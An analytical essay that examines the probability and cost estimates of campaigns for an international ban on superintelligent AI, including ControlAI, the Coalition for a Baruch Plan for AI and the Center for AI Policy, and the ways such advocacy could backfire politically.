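In a 2025 appeal for donations, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI estimated that it had a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump, and that he would then have a 10–30% chance of succeeding. It put the overall chance of success at 1–3%, but multiplying the two ranges gives 0.5–4.5%. A slightly narrower range would be reasonable, since the two probabilities are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest, so this mistake matters less than the two estimates themselves.

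The 10–30% estimate has to cover everything that happens after Trump is convinced. If that means government action, negotiation, ratification and compliance, each step would need, on average, a 56–74% chance of success. This is very optimistic for a treaty that both the Senate and the Chinese leadership would have to accept. The estimate also doesn't subtract the chance that a treaty would happen without the campaign.

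The coalition then called the expected value of its plan "essentially infinite", because a treaty would prevent human extinction. It gave traditional advocacy a 0.1% chance of success and called its expected value near zero. But if preventing extinction has infinite value, any chance of it does too, even 0.1%, so expected value can't rank the two approaches. In the same appeal, the coalition claimed that its plan would beat almost anything else even with a 0.1% chance of success.

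Donors can avoid the problem by leaving out the value of survival. That value is the same for any two campaigns that seek the same outcome, so only the cost per percentage point of success matters. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI asked for $100,000–500,000, which with a 0.5–4.5% chance of success comes to between $22,000 and $1 million per point. Political influence over a superpower is very unlikely to be that cheap, so the probabilities are probably too high. The budget was also too low, since by October 2026 the coalition was seeking about $800,000 for the next 18 months.

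### ControlAI's estimate

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give ControlAI about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years if it has $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance if it has $500 million. They describe in detail what the money would pay for.

| | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
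|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban | About 10% | About 30% |
| Work with Congress | About 18 advocates, enough to meet every member within 3–6 months | Two or three times as many staff on US policy, with strong existing networks |
| Advertising in the US | About 2 billion views, up from about 200 million | At least a dozen views per citizen on very pessimistic assumptions |
| Advertising team | About 6 people on $100,000–200,000 | About 20 people on $200,000–400,000 |
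| Journalists, academics and religious leaders | One general team for English-speaking countries | A specialist team for each important group, and work in other regions |

With a budget of $50 million a year, ControlAI would pay $5 million a year for each percentage point. The next $450 million a year would buy 20 more points at $22.5 million each, so by ControlAI's figures, each dollar beyond the first $50 million buys less than a quarter as much. Miotti and colleagues add that the $50 million could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million, which would put the initial cost at $3–8 million per point.

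Even these prices are too low, because the budgets are annual. If winning a ban took four years, ControlAI would have spent $200 million for a 10% chance of success, or $20 million per percentage point. And if there were a 4% chance of a ban without ControlAI, the money would have added only 6 points, at about $33 million each.

ControlAI bases its plans for staff and advertising on experience. It has found, for example, that about 2% of its email subscribers contact a lawmaker when asked. It thinks it could grow its list from 180,000 to 2 million within a year, and at the same rate one appeal would produce about 40,000 responses. For advertising, ControlAI expects that an average person must see a message at least 7–10 times to remember it. Spreading the advertisements over all American adults would guarantee only about three views each, so it could instead show them to a tenth of adults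 about 30 times.

No comparable experience connects advertisements and briefings to a ban. Miotti and colleagues say in a footnote that they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", after considering six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very quickly.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as the number of advertising views per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
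4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments championing a ban understand the risk well enough to pursue one that works.
6. The major powers join, or the countries behind the ban are strong enough to deter those that don't.

ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% of clearing each of the six barriers, given success with the earlier ones, to reach 10% overall. That may be fair for the barriers within ControlAI's control, but it looks far too high for the last two, which include most of what diplomats and legislatures would have to do. If those two had a 20% chance each and the other four kept their 68%, the overall chance would be about 0.9%, and ControlAI would be paying nearly $60 million a year for each percentage point.

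### What readers objected to

Readers sharply criticised the estimate when ControlAI posted it on an online forum under the title "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and asked for a record of successful forecasting, such as past annual reports that had correctly predicted the cost and results of its programmes. Another called the title clickbait because its only support was a footnote about gut feeling, and asked why the chance at $500 million was 30% rather than 3% or 0.003%.

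Others defended ControlAI, arguing that giving a rough probability is a normal way to express confidence, and that success in forecasting contests is little evidence of whether someone can run a non-profit. But the critics objected only to ControlAI using its guess as the main reason to give money.

The authors replied that two of them had separately each guessed about 10% and 30%. One had first given each barrier a probability, but he worried that adding more barriers would push the answer down indefinitely, so he returned to his overall impression, though the exercise had lowered his guess slightly. The authors also changed the title.

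He was right to worry about long chains of steps. Someone who never gives a step more than 70% will get at most 17% with five steps and 3% with ten, even for the same plan. But returning to an overall impression doesn't fix this, because the impression may contain the optimism the exercise was meant to catch. Agreement between two colleagues is also weak evidence, since they share the same experience and hopes.

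A reader asked whether the third, fourth and fifth people ControlAI hired to brief Congress would get as many meetings as the first two. Miotti expected them to do at least as well, because the briefings improve every week and each new supporter makes the next one easier to recruit. He may be right for a while, but the members who agreed to meet first were probably the most interested, so later meetings may be harder to get and less productive.

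### How funders assess advocacy

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has dealt with the same uncertainty in climate philanthropy. *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) explains its method, which traces a grant through four uncertain steps. Another donor might have paid for the work anyway, which could change the grant's effect by a factor of 3. The effect of advocacy on a policy, the effect of the policy at home and its spread to other countries are each uncertain by a factor of at least 10. The paper multiplies these to get a total uncertainty of a factor of about 3,000.

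That total is probably too pessimistic if the steps are independent, as they assume. Four unrelated quantities seldom all turn out at the bottom of their ranges together. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities and follows a log-normal distribution (a common choice for quantities that multiply), the combined 90% range is

exp(√((ln 3)² + 3 × (ln 10)²)) ≈ 63

or about 60-fold. It grows to 3,000-fold only if the steps rise and fall together. For an AI treaty they may well do so, and some of its steps are more uncertain than those of a climate grant.

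Ackva and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably estimate what such a grant achieves in absolute terms, but that comparisons between grants can still be reliable. Two climate charities may both depend on how well advocacy generally works, so misjudging this affects both and leaves their ranking unchanged. Uncertainty about China and the Senate would likewise apply to any two campaigns trying to persuade Trump, so a donor could set it aside and ask which campaign is more likely to persuade him for the money. The method works less well for comparing the coalition with ControlAI, because ControlAI could also succeed through middle powers.

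Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a system adapted from chess, where players' ratings come from their results against one another rather than from an absolute test of skill. Such ratings could help a donor choose between treaty campaigns, but they can't show whether any campaign is good enough to fund.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, judges its grants as a group. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) that it was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the potential benefit was large enough. If it funded 20 unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. That chance would be lower for 20 treaty campaigns with the same individual odds, because one president's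 refusal could defeat all of them.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt question whether advocacy can be evaluated by measurement at all. They argue that political results depend on so many people and so much luck that a good campaign can fail and a poor one can win. Advocates also have to change tactics as opponents respond, so a funder who holds them to targets set in advance may punish good judgement. Teles and Schmitt would rather assess an organisation over many years, looking at its ability to adapt and its reputation among people who know the field.

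ControlAI takes nearly the opposite view. It models its work on a sales funnel, with a number for every stage. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate can be told to make a number "go up". They think work that relies on exceptional people and personal taste is hard to repeat, and that people doing it can easily fool themselves about their progress. They point to their success in Canada, where their one employee had no policy experience.

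Measuring its progress does help ControlAI avoid some kinds of self-deception. For example, it counts a lawmaker's statement only if it is about extinction or preventing superintelligence, not job losses. ControlAI also added a harder measure once signatures were coming in steadily, and by the spring of 2026 it had recorded 21 public declarations by British lawmakers after a briefing. But a rising count doesn't show that the treaty is any closer. Teles and Schmitt's objection applies most strongly to the later steps, when a campaign may need to drop its routine because a minister has suddenly offered to listen.

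### Whether a treaty would work

The last step, from a treaty to its intended effects, deserves more doubt than campaigners usually give it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and co-authors, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, a means of enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results.

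This evidence doesn't translate directly into a probability, because the studies measured different things and some individual treaties outside trade, such as the Montreal Protocol, have worked extremely well. But it is a good reason not to treat ratification as success, and to prefer treaties with penalties, such as MIRI's draft, over milder ones that governments would accept more readily. Weakening the text to win more signatures may raise the chance of a treaty but make it less likely to prevent anything.

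### What the industry spends

ControlAI's estimate assumes that its cause will face less opposition than most political causes. Miotti and colleagues note that American campaigns over abortion spent roughly $400 million in 2024 and those over legalising marijuana about $185 million. They think a campaign to ban superintelligence could cost far less because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income.

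However, opponents can argue that the risk is tiny, that companies will manage it, or that China would ignore a ban, so they don't have to defend extinction. Many people who badly want to live believe these things. Opponents also have money. According to figures Miotti took from news reports, Washington lobbyists earned nearly $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, 370% more than when ChatGPT appeared. Some of that presumably came from clients who only use AI or who want more regulation. An industry-backed super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, was also raising over $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulating AI. Its funders included OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

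Together these come to about $255 million, five times the budget that ControlAI hopes would give it a 10% chance, and ControlAI would spread its money over several countries. When a reader asked whether the estimate allowed for companies lobbying harder against a well-funded ControlAI, Miotti said he had assumed they would do so anyway as they approached superintelligence. This is plausible, but a ban that looked likely to pass would threaten their whole business, so their spending in 2025 is a poor guide to what they would spend against it.

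In the best study of Washington lobbying, resources explained very little of who won, so spending doesn't settle the outcome. The industry can also block the treaty by getting enough senators to doubt it, even without winning an argument about extinction.

### The Center for AI Policy

A campaign also has to last long enough to succeed. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in Washington in June 2023 to persuade Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI. In just under two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of the bills became law.

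In 2024, CAIP could raise six-figure sums after half-hour calls. In 2025, a series of donors, including Open Philanthropy, turned it down. By May it had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending, and it closed that year. Its full team of ten cost about $1.6 million a year. It averaged about six staff, so it probably spent around $1.8 million in total, or $4,500 per meeting, although that also paid for 20 events and a complete model bill.

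CAIP's director said that the donors who refused gave no specific criticism of its work. A former employee later blamed both CAIP, for hiring too quickly and putting people in unsuitable jobs, and funders, for preferring research. American tax law also made fundraising harder, because gifts to a group that mainly lobbies are not deductible and many foundations can't make them. The same employee guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent each year on AI safety. If that guess is close, ControlAI is asking for two and a half times what all direct advocacy received.

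Donors may have had unfavourable information that they chose not to share, so their refusal is some evidence against CAIP, though only weak evidence against advocacy in general. It also shows that continued funding belongs in the chain of things a campaign needs to succeed. A campaign with an 80% chance of surviving each year has only a 33% chance of lasting five years, and when it closes, most of the relationships it paid for are lost.

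CAIP's experience also conflicts with ControlAI's finding that one honest conversation about extinction is often enough to win a lawmaker over. When CAIP mentioned a ban or pause to congressional staff, it usually got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while mentioning audits got it invited back. Timing may explain part of the difference, since CAIP closed before the incidents of 2026. CAIP also dealt mostly with aides, who have to think about what could pass, whereas ControlAI's best results came from British politicians signing a general statement. If CAIP's experience is the better guide to Washington, repeating ControlAI's British results there will cost more than the group's budget assumes.

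### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be for campaigns to report all their spending, the value of unpaid work, and how many different people they met at each level of seniority. Donors could then compare the cost of meeting a chief of staff in Washington with the cost in Ottawa. Donors could also say which campaigns they would have funded if someone else had not, which would help show what an extra gift achieves.

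ControlAI could answer the readers who asked for a track record by publishing dated predictions and their results. It could state, for example, the chance that ten Republican senators will publicly support treaty talks by the end of 2027. After 30 or 40 such predictions, donors could see whether events it called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Accurate predictions about early steps would not prove that ControlAI can forecast a treaty, but consistent overconfidence about them would be a good reason to lower the 10% estimate.

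A randomised test of briefings would show whether they change what legislators do. Interviewers independent of the campaign could then talk to officials to find out who influenced a policy, since campaigns tend to overstate their own part. They would need to ask about other influences before mentioning the campaign, or politeness would distort the answers.

Estimates for the later steps need to come from history. Researchers could list every serious campaign since 1945 for a treaty limiting a weapon or technology, including forgotten ones, and record how far each got. If 3 of 40 had led to a treaty that the main powers joined, the success rate would be 7.5%, with a plausible range of about 3–20%. That range is wide, and superintelligence may be harder to limit than anything on the list. But a donor could start from that range and adjust, and a campaign that claimed a much better chance would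 have to explain what made it different.

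## How such campaigns can do harm

A campaign that convinces a leader of the wrong thing, or provokes a powerful opponent, could make a treaty less likely. There are six main ways this could happen, discussed here from the best supported by evidence to the most speculative.

### Warnings that make leaders want the technology

Anyone who warns leaders that a technology could destroy the world also tells them how powerful it is. The leaders may believe the warning and decide to build the technology before a rival does.

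The physicist Leo Szilard wanted that reaction in 1939. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he drafted a letter suggesting that the United States start its own nuclear work, and Albert Einstein signed it. Much like the campaigners who now try to reach President Trump, Szilard worked through a go-between. This was the economist Alexander Sachs, who had access to President Roosevelt and advised Szilard to get a more prestigious signatory. Sachs read the papers aloud at the White House on 11 October but didn't convince Roosevelt. He returned for breakfast the next morning and, by his own account, won the president over with a story about Napoleon turning away the inventor of the steamship.

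Einstein's letter to Roosevelt at first produced only a slow-moving committee and $6,000 for materials. The stronger push came from Britain, where scientists calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Roosevelt approved full-scale development only in January 1942. The Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020) repeats the usual view that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, but the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in a post on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, which Gizmodo republished, that it was less central to the project's success than people realise. Szilard probably brought the American programme forward a little, but the British findings would have reached Washington without him.

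Silence might not have prevented a race either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

The AI companies are a more recent example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the first people to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously. Alton recounts in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, Peter Thiel, and that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI now hopes to recruit Thiel for its treaty. Altman reasoned as Szilard had about Germany when he wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from building AI, and that someone other than Google should build it first.

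Altman's remark is better evidence than most claims about influence because it comes directly from a founder. But he made it publicly about one of his fiercest critics, so he may have been teasing. Google was also investing heavily in AI by then, and DeepMind could have found another investor. The warnings probably changed who built advanced AI, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone would build it.

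A warning can backfire even if it raises a leader's estimate of the risk. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, a catastrophe at −1,000 and a treaty at 0. If a briefing convinces it that racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, it will want the treaty. But if the same briefing also convinces it that the winner would dominate the world, it may value winning at 100. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so the government races despite believing in the danger. It would want the treaty only if it put the risk above about 9%.

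Some American politicians already reason like this. According to Common Dreams (2026), Senator Ted Cruz has said that if "killer robots" are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Representative Greg Casar's version of the warning is that no one can win the AI arms race. This is safer because it gives listeners no prize to compete for.

By 2026, however, the most powerful leaders learned little about AI's value from a warning. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI executives showed Trump an early version of their video generator at a campaign stop in June 2024. Since then, he and Xi have watched companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. The objection is well supported for the years when the companies were starting up, but much weaker for a White House briefing today. It still has some force in countries whose leaders have paid little attention to AI.

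### Weak measures that relieve the pressure

An official who faces a demand for a treaty can offer a weaker agreement instead. If the public and the press then lose interest, the campaign has gained a weak agreement but lost its small chance of a strong one.

The best evidence is the 1963 test ban, which Norman Cousins helped bring about. Once the tests moved underground, voters no longer had to worry about fallout in their children's milk, and the movement against testing shrank quickly. The United States exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it, and a complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate and has still not come into force.

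American politicians have offered several small measures on AI. The Straits Times calls Trump's June order on cybersecurity "largely toothless". In September the House of Representatives prepared to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would protect households from higher energy bills caused by data centres. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes this as a nod to voters' anxiety about AI, but the bill does not address the risk of losing control of AI. In the same week Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies, not Congress, should police safety. Two weeks later the White House Accord set up almost exactly that arrangement, and opponents of a law can now cite it.

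These measures have so far shown little sign of reducing the demand for stronger ones. Eight weeks after the June order, employees of the AI companies published their statement about slowing down, and two months after the accord, Dario Amodei was asking for legislation. The incidents had continued in the meantime, which may explain the difference from 1963.

The ozone agreements also show that a weak treaty can lead to a strong one, since states went from a convention without limits to a complete phase-out in five years. During that time, scientists kept reporting damage to the ozone layer, and the parties had regular chances to tighten the rules. Treaty campaigners could therefore accept a small measure if it comes with a review date or produces information that would support the next step. The White House Accord's outside auditors might provide such information if they can publish their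 findings.

Miotti and colleagues expect pressure for half-measures at every stage. They think the only sufficient protection is for politicians to understand that preventing superintelligence is necessary for survival, which is one reason ControlAI talks only about extinction. That approach may work on a committed backbencher, but a minister who has to settle for what colleagues will accept can understand the danger and still compromise.

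### Warnings from people with something to sell

One form of regulatory capture is asking for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If testing a model cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, but 10% at a rival earning $100 million.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces the charge to a May 2025 podcast, in which he called worries about uncontrollable AI legitimate but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. By October 2025 he was calling the company's policy a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the plan for an industry-funded regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

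When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". His post, most of which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without permission. He said they faced huge legal liability for any damaging cyberattack, so caution was good business. He also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If the companies refused to slow down unless they got the rules they wanted, he wrote, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture.

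Parts of this are persuasive. Evaluators should not depend on the companies they evaluate, and a company that says its product might kill everyone should be prepared to stop selling it. But Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence while accusing them of wanting to suspend competition law and form a cartel. Such an agreement might be illegal, so the companies have good reason to ask the government first.

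The companies have also partly met his test by pausing or postponing some of their training. Freedom Bunker published its praise of Sacks the day after Anthropic announced its delay, so making a sacrifice doesn't necessarily win over people who already distrust the company.

A ban on superintelligence is less open to the charge than a licensing scheme is, because it would stop the leading companies from building their most valuable future products. But under MIRI's draft treaty, the companies that were ahead when it took effect would stay ahead, because their existing models would remain in use. To answer Sacks, campaigners would have to say what would happen to that advantage.

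### Whether the calls hardened Trump's position

A warning could do harm if it came from a source that a neutral leader distrusts and turned that leader into an opponent, but the dates suggest that Trump was never neutral.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trump's science adviser has dismissed existential risk, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering |
| May 2026 | Trump calls off an order on AI testing to protect the American lead |
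| 10 September | Trump says he has no concerns about human extinction |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 14 September | Trump blames the warnings on a "SICK conspiracy" |
| 22 September | Trump rejects a "globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN |
| Late September | Trump agrees to an AI dialogue with Xi and signs the White House Accord |

The first entry comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Trump's advisers therefore viewed AI risk in much the same way eleven months before Amodei's essay, and Trump rejected the idea of extinction two days before the essay appeared.

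Trump's language became harsher. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes him blaming "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accusing Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he told the UN the warnings came from the same people who had promoted "the Russia hoax". In May he had presented AI mainly as a contest with China, but now he also connected the warnings to his enemies at home, which makes it more embarrassing for him to change his mind. The essay may have contributed, but so may the Anthropic researcher's resignation that week and the approaching midterm elections.

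His actions did not harden in the same way, since he agreed to two modest measures by the end of the month. Flattery didn't help either. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, and that both governments rejected a slowdown within days. It also quotes Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor, who called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" from a company trying to keep a vanishing lead.

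So company heads make poor messengers to these two governments, but there is little evidence that they made the policy of either worse. Campaigners might do better to send people with nothing to gain, such as retired officers or bank supervisors.

### Losing one of the parties

Even with every Democrat in favour, a treaty would need the votes of up to 11 of the other 44 US senators. If each of the 44 independently had a 30% chance of voting for it, the treaty would have about an 81% chance of passing, compared with only about 6% if each had a 15% chance. In practice, senators tend to follow their party, so if Republicans came to see the treaty as a Democratic cause, it could lose almost all of their votes at once.

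A campaign can make its issue partisan, as may have happened with climate change. In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Miotti and colleagues partly blame environmentalists, who they think welcomed anyone with good feelings about the environment and became tied to anti-capitalist groups. Others would put more blame on fossil fuel companies and politicians of both parties.

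Trump himself has compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He told the UN that the people warning about AI were those who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* points out that the UN climate report he had in mind did not say this. It also quotes Henry Hoffmann, chair of the University of Chicago's computer science department, who complained that Trump and the UN Secretary-General both "push people to pick a team".

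The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid this outcome with its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* lists the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy among the speakers, along with Democrats, a trade union leader and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Nearly 300 people heard Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, speak one after the other.

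Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI is dangerous but agreed on very little else. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty, while Bannon wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Bannon also preferred a presidential order to a law from Congress, and accused the companies of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI hoped that Bannon, among others, would bring Trump a treaty. He already believes AI is dangerous, but the measures he wants against China would make an agreement with Beijing harder.

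Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the following week, and both sponsors came from the left. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had backed a pause the day after the assembly. The senators who asked Trump to consider a mutual pause were also all Democrats. Politicians from both parties are willing to appear together to say that AI worries them, but so far those asking for a slowdown in writing have come mostly from the left.

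Voters were less divided, at least in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a poll published that October with the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. Transformer's account of that poll gives no figures by party, and both surveys came before Trump tied the warnings to his opponents.

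The evidence therefore shows a risk of harm more than harm that has already happened. Campaigners can reduce that risk by finding a Republican sponsor before they publish a bill, even if the bill has to be narrower. In a parliament where one party has a majority, persuading that party may be enough, though a later government could still withdraw from the treaty.

### Influence that the public can't see

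Some people would also object to private persuasion on moral grounds, even if it did the campaign no practical harm. A treaty on AI would affect everyone, yet a few campaigners and their donors would have chosen who heard the argument and how.

The coalition's Strategic Memo profiles the personalities and motives of the people it hopes will influence Trump. Lobbyists and diplomats also study the people they meet, and it isn't dishonest to discuss banks with a Treasury Secretary and faith with a pope. Tailoring a message becomes dishonest if campaigners make contradictory promises, such as telling Bannon that a treaty would contain China while telling Chinese officials that it would give them chips. It becomes manipulative if they use a profile to exploit a weakness, such as vanity, to bypass someone's judgement. The coalition comes close to this when it pitches the treaty as Trump's signature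 achievement.

To its credit, the coalition has published the memo, so its targets can read what it wrote about them. But this may make the profiles less useful, because most people dislike learning that a stranger has analysed their psychology to influence them.

Donors can also pay for staff inside government. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It also described the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Another Politico report that year examined how people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, influenced Rishi Sunak's AI policy in Britain. Critics said the advisers drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination.

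Scientific societies have sent experts to Congress on similar fellowships since the 1970s. The offices choose their fellows and know who pays them, and Congress badly needs people who understand AI. But voters rarely know who pays these advisers, and an adviser who works in an office every day has far more influence than someone who visits to give a briefing. Publishing each adviser's funder and duties would answer much of the criticism.

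ControlAI takes a more open approach. It names honesty, openness and democracy as its principles, publishes the statement it asks legislators to sign, and gives politicians and the public the same basic argument about extinction. Miotti and colleagues reject "sophisticated persuasion schemes" in favour of telling people the truth. Their plans do include some marketing techniques, such as researching audiences' behaviour and testing versions of advertisements against each other, and they have already paid some online presenters to cover the subject. Still, politicians from different parties could compare their ControlAI briefings without feeling deceived.

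It is hard to show that any AI campaign has lost a decision because of secrecy. Roosevelt's suspicion of Bohr's go-betweens is a better example than anything from 2026. But Sacks's remark about METR shows how opponents use connections between donors, evaluators and companies. A campaign that had hidden such connections would be in much more trouble when they came out.

### A treaty that states would regret

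A campaign could also do harm by succeeding, if the result is a bad treaty. Governments frightened by an accident might sign a treaty within months, and it could give a few people too much power or reassure the public without controlling AI.

MIRI's draft shows how the first could happen. The United States and China would dominate its council and could block inspections of themselves. Because the draft allows strikes on suspected sites, a mistaken suspicion could also start a war between nuclear powers. The two governments might also exempt their own armed forces while restricting private companies, and then only they would have the most capable systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI already leaves out national defence, so such an exemption is plausible.

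A treaty can give false reassurance. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. An AI treaty without inspectors might be worse than none if honest states stopped work and a dishonest one did not.

Protecting a treaty against concentrated power can make its limits harder to update. Requiring every member's consent to an amendment protects small states, but the treaty's limits on computing power would soon be out of date as training methods improved. MIRI chose a small council so that the limits could change quickly, and accepted that this would concentrate power. A compromise would let the council tighten a limit for a year, after which the change would lapse unless most members approved it.

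Nobody can test this objection, because no state has signed a treaty limiting advanced AI. Of the six objections, it has the weakest evidence, and it matters only if a campaign succeeds, which is unlikely. But campaigners should not ignore it, because the possible harm is the largest. An early draft of the treaty gives lawyers, soldiers and smaller states time to find its faults. If campaigners don't prepare one, officials may have to write it in the weeks after an accident, when they would have the least time to notice mistakes.
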